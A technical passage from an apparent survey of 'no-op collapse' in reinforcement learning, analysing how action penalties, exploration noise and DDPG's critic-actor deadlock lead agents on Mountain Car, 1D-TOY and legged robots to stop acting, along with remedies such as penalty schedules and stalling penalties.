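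DDPG with parameter noise is a fairer comparison with GEP because it also varies the policy. But it makes small changes around the current policy, while GEP at first draws every parameter afresh from between −1 and 1. The two DDPG variants learned from the same reward, but one found the goal almost twice as often as the other, so the kind of perturbation also matters.

*Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues, 2022) provides stronger evidence of this. It compares Gaussian noise, which is drawn independently at every step, with Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, which drifts so that each value is close to the last. A free swing of the car takes about 72 steps, so Gaussian noise largely cancels itself out within one swing, while Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise can push in the same direction for most of it.

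Hollenstein and colleagues first drove the car with noise alone. The average return was −30.2 for Gaussian noise with a strength (σ) of 0.6 and −30.4 for Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise with a σ of 0.5. They then trained three algorithms with each kind of noise. The agents learned the task with Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise but failed with Gaussian noise, even though the two had produced nearly the same average return on their own.

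The two kinds of noise gave equal returns but probably incurred different penalties for accelerating. Gaussian noise of that strength should incur a penalty of 30.2 over 1,000 steps, once the throttle is limited to between −1 and 1. This matches the measured return exactly, so the car seems never to have reached the goal. The same calculation for the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, with the listed settings, gives a penalty of about 38 for a failed episode. An average return of −30.4 would fit if roughly one episode in fifteen reached the goal. If so, the noise with the larger penalty was the one that led to learning, because the car sometimes reached the reward.

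The deceptive penalty for accelerating may hardly matter for agents that explore with Gaussian noise. If the noise alone never gets the car up the hill, an agent without the penalty would not find the goal either, unless its policy helped. The penalty can only do harm by suppressing useful accelerations that the policy would otherwise have added.

Two experiments would separate these causes. One would run DDPG with the same noise but with learning switched off, and count how often the car reaches the goal within 50,000 steps. If it did so in far more than 22% of trials, that would mean learning suppressed exploration. The other would keep learning on and remove the penalty for accelerating. Colas and colleagues switched off learning during exploration in one control experiment, but apparently on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, and they measured performance after later training, not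 the time to reach a goal.

### Stronger noise, and when to use it

The penalty grows with the square of the throttle, so doubling the strength of the noise roughly quadruples the penalty for exploring, until the throttle reaches its limits. If large penalties were the only reason agents stand still, stronger noise should make them do so more often.

In Colas and colleagues' experiments, one group of DDPG agents used action noise with a constant σ of 0.3. Another started at 0.6 and decreased the noise steadily to zero over 500,000 steps. Both groups had the same average noise over training, but the second had nearly twice as much during the first 50,000 steps. The second group performed significantly better, which Colas and colleagues explain by the stronger early noise helping agents find the goal more often. Agents with no noise did poorly.

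When the agent first reaches the goal matters because, until then, the replay buffer contains only penalties for accelerating. Afterwards it also contains the reward of 100, and the critic can learn to assign a higher value to some pushes. If the agent takes a long time to reach the goal, the actor will already have moved towards zero throttle, so getting there depends more on the exploration noise.

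Hollenstein and colleagues tried five noise strengths, from 0.1 to 1.7, on six tasks. Stronger noise correlated with worse learning on average across the tasks (−0.31), but with better learning on Mountain Car (0.58). On Mountain Car, it also correlated with higher returns during exploration (0.37), despite the extra penalty for accelerating, presumably because the car reached the goal more often. The learned policy's performance correlated more closely with the return during exploration (0.94) and with how much of the range of positions and speeds the agent covered while exploring (0.87) than with noise strength.

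Strong noise doesn't help on every task. On Hopper, a one-legged robot that easily falls over, stronger noise went with worse learning (a correlation of −0.87). Hollenstein and colleagues recommend testing which noise strength suits each task and reducing the noise during training. A room full of vases may be more like Hopper than Mountain Car, since bigger random movements also break more vases.

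More recent work on robot arms and hands also suggests that noise late in training matters less. López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to... Red?*, tested 49 schedules that changed how strongly the noise at each step resembled the noise at the previous step. The setting at the end of training made no difference to how efficiently the robots learned or to their final performance. But the study varied the persistence of the noise, not its strength, and its robots lost a point at every step until they reached the goal, even if they stood still.

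### Exploring first and learning afterwards

If learning from penalties spoils exploration, a designer can postpone the learning. Colas and colleagues did this with GEP-PG. GEP first explores for 50 episodes without regard to reward, but the agent stores every reward and penalty it receives. DDPG then starts with all this experience in its replay buffer, so its first updates can draw on successes as well as penalties.

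This works with DDPG because DDPG is off-policy, so it can learn from actions another policy chose. López and Cruz rely on the same property when they replace an algorithm's usual noise with another kind without changing what the algorithm is trying to learn. Colas and colleagues say GEP-PG can't be combined with PPO because PPO is on-policy and has no replay buffer.

On Continuous Mountain Car, GEP alone quickly found a good policy and kept it, since it stores every policy it has tried. GEP-PG, which combines GEP with DDPG, did only slightly better than ordinary DDPG, even though its buffer typically contained successful episodes. So besides having difficulty finding the reward, DDPG can fail to use a reward it has already found. On Half-Cheetah, where GEP alone did worst, GEP-PG outperformed DDPG.

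Researchers who study exploration sometimes remove the penalties for acting. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) removed all the original rewards from the task, placed three new reward points at random, and measured how many combinations of position and speed each agent visited. This avoids the deceptive signal but no longer tests whether an agent can overcome it. Ignoring a side-effect penalty during exploration is also acceptable only where damage doesn't matter, such as in a simulator.

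Another remedy gives the agent a better signal before it reaches the goal. Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning*, study rewards of the form

$$F = \gamma\,\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)$$

where the designer chooses the function $\phi$ to be higher in more promising states. Over a long run, these extra rewards cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so they leave the best policy unchanged. For the car, $\phi$ could be its total energy, from height and speed combined. A well-timed push would then earn something at once, which could outweigh its cost. Xiao and colleagues tested this kind of reward, and a variant that also depends on the action, and report that agents learned faster and earned more on Mountain Car.

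A designer could also penalize waiting. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* uses a version of the task with no time limit, in which the agent loses $1 + 0.1a^2$ at every step. An idle step then loses nearly as much reward as one at full throttle. The penalty for waiting doesn't by itself make a push look better than no push, because both incur it. Removing the time limit matters more, because an episode then ends only when the car reaches the goal.

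### Newer algorithms

Two successors to DDPG are TD3, which corrects DDPG's tendency to overestimate values, and SAC, which learns a randomized policy and adds a reward for keeping it random. Banerjee, Chen and colleagues trained TD3, SAC, PPO and PPO's predecessor TRPO on Continuous Mountain Car with default settings (*Optimal Actor-Critic Policy with Optimized Training Datasets*, 2021). All four often got stuck without reaching the goal.

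| Algorithm | Average return |
|---|---|
| SAC | 86.2 |
| TRPO | 66.5 |
| TD3 | 26.2 |
| PPO | −5.9 |

These averages overstate how well the first three algorithms did, because Banerjee and colleagues included only their successful policies in the comparison. PPO had no successful policies. Its return of −5.9 corresponds to a typical throttle of about 0.24 if episodes ran to the time limit, compared with 0.58 for an agent that picks its throttle uniformly at random. So PPO had learned to use the engine less but not to reach the goal, which looks very much like no-op collapse.

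The failure persisted in 2026. López, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL*, trained SAC and TD3 on this task with several kinds of noise, ten times each. White noise is independent at every step. Pink noise is more persistent, and red noise more persistent still. The scores summarise returns over the whole of training, in standard deviations above or below the average for that algorithm:

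| Noise | SAC | TD3 |
|---|---|---|
| White | −1.70 | −0.39 |
| Pink | 0.69 | −0.40 |
| Red | 0.79 | −0.44 |
| Ornstein–Uhlenbeck | not tested | 2.39 |

SAC did much worse with white noise, its usual setting, than with pink or red. TD3 scored far higher with Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise than with the six other kinds, which gave almost identical scores. The kind of noise accounts for about 95% of the variation among TD3 runs, so runs with the same noise must have scored nearly alike. This pattern is consistent with almost every agent with Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise learning the task and almost none of the others doing so. However, López and colleagues don't report success rates for this task, and they kept training short because they were mainly interested in early exploration.

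Persistence alone can't explain the TD3 result, since red noise is also very persistent and didn't help. Noise strength may have contributed. With the settings that Hollenstein and colleagues list, the standard deviation of Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise eventually reaches about 1.8 times its nominal σ. If López and colleagues used the same σ and those settings throughout, their Ornstein–Uhlenbeck agents also explored with more force.

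## 1D-TOY: why a reward found late may not be used

On Continuous Mountain Car, DDPG could fail to learn from a reward that was already in its replay buffer. *The problem with DDPG* (Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud, 2019) shows how this can happen in a far simpler task with no penalty, where nothing in the reward discourages the agent from reaching the goal.

In 1D-TOY, the agent moves a point along a line from 0 to 1, and every episode starts at 0. At each step the agent chooses a move $a$ between −0.1 and 0.1, which takes the point from $s$ to $s + a$, stopping at either end of the line. If $s + a$ is below zero, the agent earns a reward of 1 and the episode ends, so any move to the left from the starting point succeeds. If the agent hasn't succeeded after 50 steps, the episode ends and a new one starts.

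### What the actor learns from a reward

Write $\pi(s)$ for the action that DDPG's actor chooses in state $s$. For every step it samples from the buffer, DDPG moves the critic's estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

or towards $r$ alone if the episode ended there. It then changes the actor's parameters $\psi$ in the direction

$$\frac{\partial \pi(s)}{\partial \psi} \cdot \left.\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial a}\right|_{a=\pi(s)}$$

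The critic's target estimates the return if the agent follows the actor from the next state onwards, even if the stored episode went differently and reached the goal. The actor's update uses the critic's slope at the action the actor currently chooses. It doesn't use the stored action or its reward, so a success can affect the actor only by changing that slope.

If the actor learns much faster than the critic, it stays close to the action the critic rates highest, and DDPG behaves much like Q-learning. The failures in 1D-TOY arise when the critic learns faster and its estimates come to reflect the value of the current actor's policy, however bad that policy is.

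### Failures despite regular rewards

Matheron and colleagues trained DDPG 10,000 times from different random starting points. With Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, 94% of the runs succeeded. This noise restarts from zero in every episode, so it is weak during the first few steps, when the agent is next to the reward. Poor exploration could therefore explain the failures.

To rule that out, they switched to noise that replaces the actor's choice with a uniformly random move on 10% of steps. Half of those moves go left, so every episode has at least a 5% chance of success on its first step, whatever the actor does. About 1% of runs still failed after 100,000 steps.

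In every failed run, the actor had settled on moving right at full speed from every position. Such an agent still reaches the reward by chance in about one episode in 20. After each unsuccessful episode, DDPG trained on 5,000 samples from the buffer, of which about six on average contained a reward, but the agent still didn't learn to seek it.

Success depended strongly on when the agent first found the reward:

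| First reward | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Within the first 50 steps | 100% |
| After more than 50 steps | 96% |
| Not within the first 1,600 steps | 87% |

The agent found the reward within 50 steps in 63% of runs. DDPG trained only between episodes in this experiment, so in those runs even the first update could use data from a success.

Matheron and colleagues conclude that there is a critical period early in training for finding the reward. The table alone doesn't prove that a late reward causes failure, because an actor that has already moved to the right will also find the reward later. Other experiments show how the actor moves to the right and why it may stay there.

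### How the deadlock forms

Matheron and colleagues removed the reward and trained the networks on random states and actions to test whether the actor would stay roughly where it started. In all ten runs shown, the actor quickly moved to one extreme, either full speed left everywhere or full speed right everywhere. This took about as many steps as the critical period.

The critic's estimates start close to zero but not perfectly flat, and the actor follows whatever slope they have. Optimisers that rescale gradients, such as Adam, can speed this up because they turn even a tiny slope into large updates.

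An actor that drifts left solves the task. If it drifts right, learning can stop altogether:

1. The actor chooses 0.1 in every state.
2. The critic learns the value of that policy. An action that takes the point below zero is worth 1. Any other action is worth 0, because the actor would then keep moving right and never reach the reward.
3. The critic's estimate is now flat around 0.1, with a sudden jump where $s + a$ falls below zero. The slope at the actor's choice is zero, so the actor stops changing.
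4. The critic's targets now equal its estimates for every possible sample, including the rewarded ones, so the critic stops changing too.

The updates in the five rooms shrank as the agent entered less often, but they never reached zero. Here they can be exactly zero.

Matheron and colleagues tested this explanation by letting the optimal policy choose every action after 20,000 steps, while DDPG's networks kept learning from the results. Every new episode then succeeded on its first step, but the agents that were already stuck did not recover. More exploration couldn't have helped them, since they were already receiving ideal experience.

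Q-learning with two actions, left and right, wouldn't have this problem. After one success at the start, it would give left a higher value than right and choose it. DDPG can't compare every action because there are infinitely many, so it relies on the actor to find a good one.

### Why most agents recover

The actor drifts right in about half of all runs, but only 1% of runs fail. Roughly 49 in 50 of the actors that drift right must therefore recover, which the four steps above don't explain.

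According to Matheron and colleagues, the actor can recover because a neural network can't represent a sudden jump exactly. The critic usually turns the jump into a slope, and if that slope extends as far as the actor's choice, the actor follows it back towards the reward. The critic may also learn slowly enough for the actor to move before the estimate flattens.

In the failed run they examined, the critic's estimate had a small peak at the actor's choice and a dip between that choice and the rewarded actions. The actor was therefore stuck on a local peak, not on the completely flat surface that the proof describes.

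### Adding a penalty

The proof covers deterministic actors in deterministic environments with sparse rewards. If the agent can earn a reward $r$ only at the end of an episode, an action's value under a fixed actor is $\gamma^N r$, where $N$ is the number of further steps needed to reach the reward. A small change in the action usually leaves $N$ unchanged, so the value is flat between sudden jumps. The proof also assumes that the critic learns the actor's values exactly. It applies to TD3, which uses the same two kinds of update, but not to the PPO agents in SafeLife and MysteryPath, which sample their actions from learned probabilities.

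Matheron and colleagues extend the argument to rewards that don't end the episode, provided the actor receives exactly zero at every step. An idle actor under stepwise inaction meets this condition, unless the surroundings produce a reward by themselves. All the later rewards in its value are then zero, which leaves

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a)$$

where $r$ includes the penalty. A harmless step towards the goal is worth nothing, and a harmful one is worth only its penalty. This is true even if the buffer contains an episode in which the same step led to the goal, because the critic's target assumes that the agent will stand still afterwards. Only the last step before the reward gets a positive value. Finding the reward therefore need not end no-op collapse, at least for an agent that learns in this way.

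A penalty early in training may also bias the drift. In 1D-TOY the actor is about equally likely to drift left or right. If a side-effect penalty made the actions needed for the task look worse than doing nothing, more agents would drift away from the task. A penalty that grows smoothly with the size of the action, like the one for accelerating on Mountain Car, would also create a slope back towards inaction where 1D-TOY has a flat region.

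This second point is an inference, because Matheron and colleagues didn't add penalties to 1D-TOY, and they removed the penalty for using the motors from their larger tasks. A penalty could sometimes even help. If the agent in 1D-TOY lost a little reward for large moves in either direction, its actor would stay near zero, where the smallest move to the left earns the reward.

### Possible remedies

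The most direct remedy is to search for better actions far from the actor's current choice. Matheron and colleagues tested a version called DDPG-argmax, which samples 100 random actions, finds the one the critic rates highest and trains the actor to choose it. About half of the sampled moves in 1D-TOY go left, so the flat region no longer traps the actor. The success rate quickly reached 100%. The method doesn't scale well to robots with many motors, because 100 samples cover too few of the possible combinations of motor commands.

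SAC, which has a stochastic actor, also solved 1D-TOY quickly. Another option is to train the actor towards a stored action whenever that action did better than expected, so that a success affects the actor directly. Zimmer and Weng (2019) justify this kind of update theoretically, and it had worked well in earlier experiments. Rewarding progress towards the goal would also remove the flat regions, but Matheron and colleagues didn't test this because such rewards depend on the task and can mislead the agent.

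They also suggest that basing the critic's target on the best next action, as Q-learning does, would be enough. But the actor's update would probably have to change too. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a perfect critic of this kind would value every leftward move from the start at 1 and almost every other move at 0.99, since the agent could still go left on the next step. The critic's estimate would still be flat, so an actor that follows its slope would get no guidance. Perrin-Gilbert (2024), in *AFU*, likewise warns that an actor trained on the slope would remain prone to DDPG's failures even with a better critic.

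In a version of Half-Cheetah that gave a reward only when the robot ran fast enough, DDPG-argmax did better than DDPG. Matheron and colleagues then let a well-trained policy take over in one of every 20 episodes, so the buffer always contained good runs. DDPG improved a lot but still didn't fully solve the task, while DDPG-argmax performed about the same as before. This suggests that DDPG had trouble both finding the reward and using it. The researchers caution that other known problems, such as overestimated values, may also contribute in a task this complex.

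### Later tests

SAC can get stuck too. Perrin-Gilbert, who co-wrote the 1D-TOY study, shows this in a single-step task where the agent chooses a number between −1 and 1. The reward is 0 for any choice below −0.6. For any other choice, it is 5 minus 100 times the squared distance from 0.1.

This resembles no-op collapse more closely than 1D-TOY does. The best action, 0.1, earns 5, but a uniformly random action loses about 14 on average, so the agent can avoid such losses by choosing actions below −0.6.

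SAC began with 1,000 random actions, and its critic learned the rewards almost perfectly. But while the actor was still choosing from a wide range of actions, its updates pushed it towards −1. Its range then narrowed, and it remained in the safe region. To reach the best action, it would have had to pass through actions that lose up to 44. After 20,000 steps it was still there, although the critic correctly rated 0.1 far higher.

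Perrin-Gilbert fixes this by training a separate estimate of the best action, partly from actions in the buffer. When the critic's slope would move the actor away from that estimate, the new algorithm removes the part of the update that points the wrong way. It quickly solved the one-step task but made little difference on seven standard robot tasks, possibly because actors seldom get stuck this way in those tasks.

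Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions*, report a similar problem in more complex tasks. DDPG and TD3 actors tend to get stuck at local peaks when robots handle objects or move under restrictions. The researchers train several actors and use the action that the critic rates highest. They also use simplified versions of the critic that are easier for an actor to follow. Their agents found the best actions more often. *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (2025) avoids the problem by not using an actor.

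Futuhi, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *ETGL-DDPG*, compare ways of helping DDPG find rewards with ways of helping it use them. They added three changes to DDPG separately and tested each on six sparse-reward tasks, with five runs per task:

| Change | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| Search stored experience for routes to rarely visited places | Largest improvement overall |
| Keep successful episodes in a second buffer and sample them more as training goes on | Better in four tasks, no better in one, worse in one |
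| In successful episodes, use the actual return as the critic's target | Better in two tasks, worse in two |

The third change comes closest to addressing the deadlock, because the critic's target for a successful episode no longer depends on what the actor would do next. Futuhi and colleagues attribute this change's mixed results to the greater randomness of returns over many steps. In the hardest maze, DDPG never reached the goal without the improved search, even with the other two changes combined, because it had found no rewards for them to use.

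## Legged robots that learn to stand still

MysteryPath and Continuous Mountain Car reward the agent only when it reaches a goal, so it can collect many penalties before its first reward. Designers of walking robots usually reward forward motion at every time step. Several research groups report no-op collapse in these robots too, which suggests that early penalties can do harm even when the reward is easy to find.

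Engineers penalize legged robots for motor effort, jerky movement and hard contact with the ground, rather than for side effects, so that a gait learned in simulation will also work on a real machine. But a robot that stands still incurs almost none of these penalties, much like an idle agent under a stepwise inaction baseline.

### One reward and nine penalties

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, trained a four-legged robot called A1 to walk over uneven ground. RMA stands for Rapid Motor Adaptation, a method that lets the robot adjust its gait within a second to a slippery floor or a heavy load. Training used PPO in simulation. At each step, the robot's reward was the weighted sum of ten terms, all of them penalties except the first:

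| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Forward motion | Forward speed, up to 0.35 m/s | 20 |
| Sideways motion and turning | Squared sideways speed and turning rate | 21 |
| Work | Motor torque times change in joint angle | 0.002 |
| Ground impact | Squared change in the forces on the feet | 0.02 |
| Smoothness | Squared change in motor torque | 0.001 |
| Action magnitude | Squared size of the joint commands | 0.07 |
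| Joint speed | Squared speed of the joints | 0.002 |
| Orientation | Squared roll and pitch of the body | 1.5 |
| Vertical motion | Squared vertical speed | 2.0 |
| Foot slip | Squared speed of feet touching the ground | 0.8 |

Kumar and colleagues write in the main text that a robot trained naively with this reward "learns to stay in place" because of the penalties on joint movement, but in the supplement that it "learns to fall". Both behaviours limit the penalties. An episode ends early if the robot's body drops below 0.28 m or tilts too far, and none of the ten reward terms penalises that ending. If every step brings a net loss, the robot loses least by falling at once.

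Neither standing still nor falling is the best policy under this reward. In simulated tests, the fully trained robot earned an average of 5.22 points per step from the first two reward terms, out of a possible 7. At full weight, the penalties for its measured smoothness and ground impact would subtract about 0.2 points. The other six penalties would have to total more than 5 points per step before standing still became better than walking. So if a robot learns to stand or fall, training has failed to find the better policy, and the penalty weights aren't too high.

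### Why a reward at every step isn't enough

The robot gets feedback on its forward speed at every time step, but an untrained robot flails and barely moves forward, so it incurs large penalties and earns little reward.

Exploration noise alone can incur a large penalty. Kumar and colleagues never let the standard deviation of the noise in the robot's commands fall below 0.2. If the commands are joint angles in radians, as the paper describes, noise of that size changes the torque in each of the 12 motors by about 16 newton-metres from one step to the next. At full weight, the smoothness penalty for these changes is about 2.9 points per step. To offset this penalty, the robot would have to average 0.15 m/s, over 40% of the highest speed that earns a reward.

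The robot incurs this penalty whether it is trying to walk or to stand, so the noise by itself favours falling, which ends the episode, over standing. This may be why the supplement describes a different outcome from the main text.

Clumsy steps add penalties that standing avoids. Turning at half a radian per second loses the robot 5.25 points, as much as it earns by walking forward at 0.26 m/s. Moving cautiously doesn't help either, because with all four feet planted, the robot loses by leaning back the little it earned by leaning forward. It makes lasting progress only by taking steps, and its first steps are likely to be bad. Small changes away from standing still therefore tend to look like mistakes, as on Mountain Car, where a weak push is penalized and gets the car nowhere.

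The policy a robot starts with also matters. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee et al., 2019), the network sets target positions for the joints, so an untrained robot already more or less stands. It therefore starts training close to the no-op policy.

No-op collapse therefore does not require sparse reward. It is enough for an unskilled on-policy learner to lose more reward than it gains by acting. PPO is on-policy, and so is TRPO, which Hwangbo and colleagues used.

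### Raising the penalties during training

Designers could avoid the collapse by leaving the penalties out, but the resulting gaits are often useless. Xing, Ree and Plancher (2026), in *MPC-Injection*, rewarded a simulated two-legged walker only for its speed, and it learned to drag its torso along the ground. A four-legged robot with a similarly simple reward learned to vibrate its legs. To prevent this, they filled a quarter of the replay buffer with experience from a conventional controller that could already walk. The two-legged walker then learned an upright gait in all five training runs with SAC and all five with TD3. The method requires an off-policy algorithm and a working controller. The rewards also had no penalties on movement, so the experiments don't show whether the method would prevent a robot from standing still.

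Hwangbo and colleagues describe the dilemma for ANYmal, a robot about the size of a dog. Low penalties on joint torque and speed led to unnatural movement, and high ones led to standing, which they call "a good local minimum". They solved this with a penalty schedule. At each training iteration, they multiplied every penalty unrelated to the task itself by a factor $k$, which started at 0.3 and rose according to

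$$k_{j+1} = k_j^{0.997}$$

where $j$ counts iterations. Kumar and colleagues adopted the same rule but started at 0.03. They applied it to the last eight terms in the table, so the penalty for turning and moving sideways had its full weight from the beginning.

Since $k$ is below 1, raising it to a power slightly below 1 makes it a little larger. After $j$ iterations it is $k_0^{(0.997^j)}$. The exponent halves about every 231 iterations, so over that time $k$ rises to its own square root. This gives:

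| Iterations | $k$, starting at 0.03 | $k$, starting at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| 230 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| 500 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

Kumar and colleagues trained the robot for 15,000 iterations of 80,000 steps each, and the penalties were light only for the first few per cent of training. By iteration 2,000, $k$ was 0.99, and the robot kept walking for the remaining 13,000 iterations under nearly the full penalty.

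At $k = 0.03$, the penalty for the exploration noise falls from 2.9 points to 0.09, and a forward speed of half a centimetre per second is enough to offset it. The robot can then get a positive net reward from practising almost from the start.

The frequent reward probably helps the schedule work. A walking robot's forward reward varies from step to step, so, unlike in MysteryPath, a small penalty stays small by comparison even if the algorithm rescales its advantages. A schedule like AUP's for λ may therefore be more reliable in locomotion than in tasks with sparse rewards.

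Hwangbo and colleagues recommend choosing a starting value that doesn't lead the robot to stand still, which they say designers can tune by watching the first hundred iterations. They suspect that many other rising schedules would work about as well. Their robot broke ANYmal's speed record by 25%, so the method can produce excellent gaits, but their ablation experiments tested the motor model, not the schedule. Kumar and colleagues plot rewards and penalties over training as evidence that the small multiplier is necessary, but they describe no run without it. For both robots, the claim that training collapses without a schedule rests on the engineers' own reports, with no published comparison.

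Designers can also protect a beginner without lowering the penalties. *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion* (2018) notes that designers usually kept energy penalties low for fear of harming learning, and that such penalties then did little to save energy. Its method keeps the energy penalty high and physically supports the simulated walker, adjusting the support to the walker's current skill, so that it can practise walking before it could manage alone.

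### Solo12 with and without a schedule

Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, provide the comparison that the earlier papers lack. Solo12 is a small, inexpensive four-legged robot. It learned with PPO to follow commands for its forward, sideways and turning speeds, and its total reward was

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{vel}} - k\, r_{\text{pen}}$$

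where $r_{\text{vel}}$ is the reward for following the command and $r_{\text{pen}}$ is the sum of all the penalties. These cover power use, foot slip, jerky movement and similar faults. The factor $k$ rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 during training. Aractingi and colleagues introduced it because the robot might otherwise learn to ignore the command and stand still.

Standing still is more attractive here than in *RMA* because it earns part of the reward for following commands. That reward is proportional to $e^{-\lVert \text{error} \rVert^2}$, so a robot that stands still when commanded to walk forward at 0.5 m/s receives 78% of the maximum. Averaged over the full range of commands, standing still earns about 32% of the maximum, and it avoids nearly all the penalties. A clumsy robot that tries to follow the commands could easily receive less total reward.

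The researchers ran each of these versions three times:

| Version | Following commands | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty schedule, rough ground added late | Best overall result | Low |
| No schedule | Poor | Low |
| Penalty schedule, rough ground from the start | Poor | Low |
| No penalties in training | Very good | High |

The robots trained without a schedule also learned more slowly, differed more from run to run and ended with a lower total reward. By the end of training, $k$ had reached 1, so the same weights applied with and without the schedule. Training without the schedule had therefore missed a better policy under those weights. The robots trained without penalties followed commands well, so the task was learnable.

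The paper describes the second version only as having no curriculum, so those robots may also have met rough ground from the start. If so, the ground could account for some of the difference, since the robots in the third version had a penalty schedule and still followed commands poorly. The paper also doesn't report that the unsuccessful robots stood still, although their low penalties and poor tracking are consistent with it. The results support using a schedule, but with three runs per version and rough ground as a possible confound, they are fairly weak evidence of how much it helps.

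Aractingi and colleagues also varied the weight on power use and tested the robots at a commanded speed of 1.5 m/s. Raising the weight from 0 to 10 cut power use from 17.7 to 7.7 watts and increased the speed error from 0.08 to 0.20 m/s. One would expect this gradual trade-off from robots that adapt sensibly to a heavier penalty. They report that training fails above 10. Yet at a weight of 20, the speed error was only 0.28 m/s, whereas a motionless robot's would have been 1.5 m/s, so the robot they measured was still moving.

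### A task reward only in the last second

In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) trained the robot ANYmal to reach a target between 1 and 5 m away in six seconds. The robot could earn the task reward only during the last second, but was penalized throughout for torque, collisions, abrupt commands and sudden movements of its joints and feet.

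The robots learned to climb stairs, jump over gaps and get out of pits, although this looks like an ideal setting for no-op collapse. With the same penalties, they did better than robots that received the position reward at every step. They reliably crossed gaps of up to 1.2 m instead of 0.65 m, and climbed stair steps of up to 0.4 m instead of 0.2 m. Rudin and colleagues didn't tune the version with the frequent reward any further, so the comparison may favour their own method. Even so, the frequency of the reward evidently doesn't alone determine whether a robot learns to move.

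One reason may be that the task reward gives partial credit. It is proportional to $1/(1+d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance to the target, so a robot benefits from any progress it has made by the end. A robot that never moves gets about 15% of the maximum on average.

Rudin and colleagues also added a temporary exploration reward:

$$r_{\text{bias}} = \frac{\dot{x} \cdot (x^* - x)}{\lVert \dot{x} \rVert\, \lVert x^* - x \rVert}$$

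Here $x$ is the robot's position, $\dot{x}$ its velocity and $x^*$ the target. The expression is 1 when the robot moves straight towards the target and −1 when it moves straight away. Speed cancels out, so even moving slowly in the right direction earns the full amount while incurring few penalties. The exploration reward is permanently removed once the task reward reaches half its maximum. Standing still earns far less than half, so the robots keep receiving the exploration reward until they have learned to approach their targets.

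Another term subtracts a fixed amount at every step where the robot is more than 0.5 m from its target and moving slower than 0.1 m/s. It was meant to stop the robots from waiting and then rushing to the target at the last moment, which discounting encourages because it shrinks later penalties.

This stalling penalty also applies to a robot that never moves, so it may have helped prevent no-op collapse. But Rudin and colleagues don't report runs without it or without the exploration reward. They report that some runs failed just because of a different random seed, which they attribute to the difficulty of predicting such a late reward. They don't say how the robots in those runs behaved.

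### Charging for inaction

A stalling penalty lowers the reward for standing still, whereas a schedule reduces the penalty for clumsy movement. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (Kidziński, Ong and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 competition whose scoring rules show how much the value of standing can matter. Competitors had to make a simulated person with a prosthetic leg walk at a requested speed. An episode lasted up to 1,000 time steps and ended early if the person fell.

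In the first round, each step earned $9 - (v-3)^2$ points, where $v$ is the speed in metres per second, so standing still earned 0. In the second round, each step earned 10 points minus the squared error in velocity and a tiny penalty for muscle effort. The requested speed started at 1.25 m/s, so standing still earned $10 - 1.25^2 \approx 8.44$ points.

Suppose a learner in the second round can either stand safely or try to walk, and the requested speed stays at 1.25 m/s. Walking perfectly earns 10,000 points, falling halfway through earns 5,000, and standing earns 8,440, so trying to walk scores higher on average only if the learner falls in fewer than about 31% of its attempts. Under the first round's formula, standing earns nothing, and even an attempt that ends in a fall scores higher if the learner was moving at a reasonable speed. The muscle penalty hardly matters here because it can't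 exceed 0.019 points per step, so a learner could settle for standing simply because a fall would lose it so many points.

A designer could subtract 8.44 points from every step in the second round, so that standing would again score zero. But subtracting more than 10 would give even perfect walking a negative score, and the best policy would be to fall immediately. Subtracting the same amount from every step matters only because falling ends the episode. It doesn't change how walking compares with standing for the same length of time. A penalty that applies only to standing, like ANYmal's stalling penalty, directly widens the gap between standing and walking, although it can also make ending the episode early more attractive.

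Penalizing inaction encourages movement whether or not it is useful, a problem that a schedule avoids. For example, a robot could escape ANYmal's stalling penalty by walking in circles at just over 0.1 m/s. When side effects are also penalized, a permanent penalty for inaction could push an agent to act when waiting would be the harmless choice. A schedule leaves the final objective as the designer intended it, but it has to give the agent enough time to learn before the penalties become heavy. It also lets the agent do more damage early in training.

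Designers can also tie the penalty to the robot's performance. In *GeCCo*, Atanassov, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained ANYmal to place its feet on a sequence of targets. The penalty for misplacing a foot, or moving one that should stay put, starts at zero and rises with the difficulty level. A robot moves up a level if it completes at least ten stages in an episode, and down a level if it completes fewer than five. If a heavier penalty made a robot stand still, it would drop to an easier level with a lighter penalty. The schedules for A1 and Solo12 lack this safeguard, because their penalties keep rising however badly the robot performs.

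The robot also receives a reward at every step for staying upright at the right height, which it could earn by standing still. But the episode ends if it makes no progress for eight seconds, so by standing still it loses the rest of that reward. Atanassov and colleagues tested several parts of their method by removing them, but not the penalty schedule or the time limit.

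## The hot stove effect: why early bad estimates go uncorrected

In several of these cases, an agent that lost reward by acting stopped acting, so it collected little of the experience that could have changed its behaviour. Something similar can happen to people and organisations. Denrell and March (2001) called this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark about a cat that, after jumping on a hot stove once, avoids cold stoves too.

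A learner that overestimates an option keeps choosing it and lowers the estimate after disappointing results, but one that underestimates an option avoids it and so never gets the results that would correct the error. Denrell and March show that this creates a bias against risky and unfamiliar options. A person or a firm can therefore look risk-averse or resistant to change without having a preference for safe or familiar options.

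### A good option lost through bad luck

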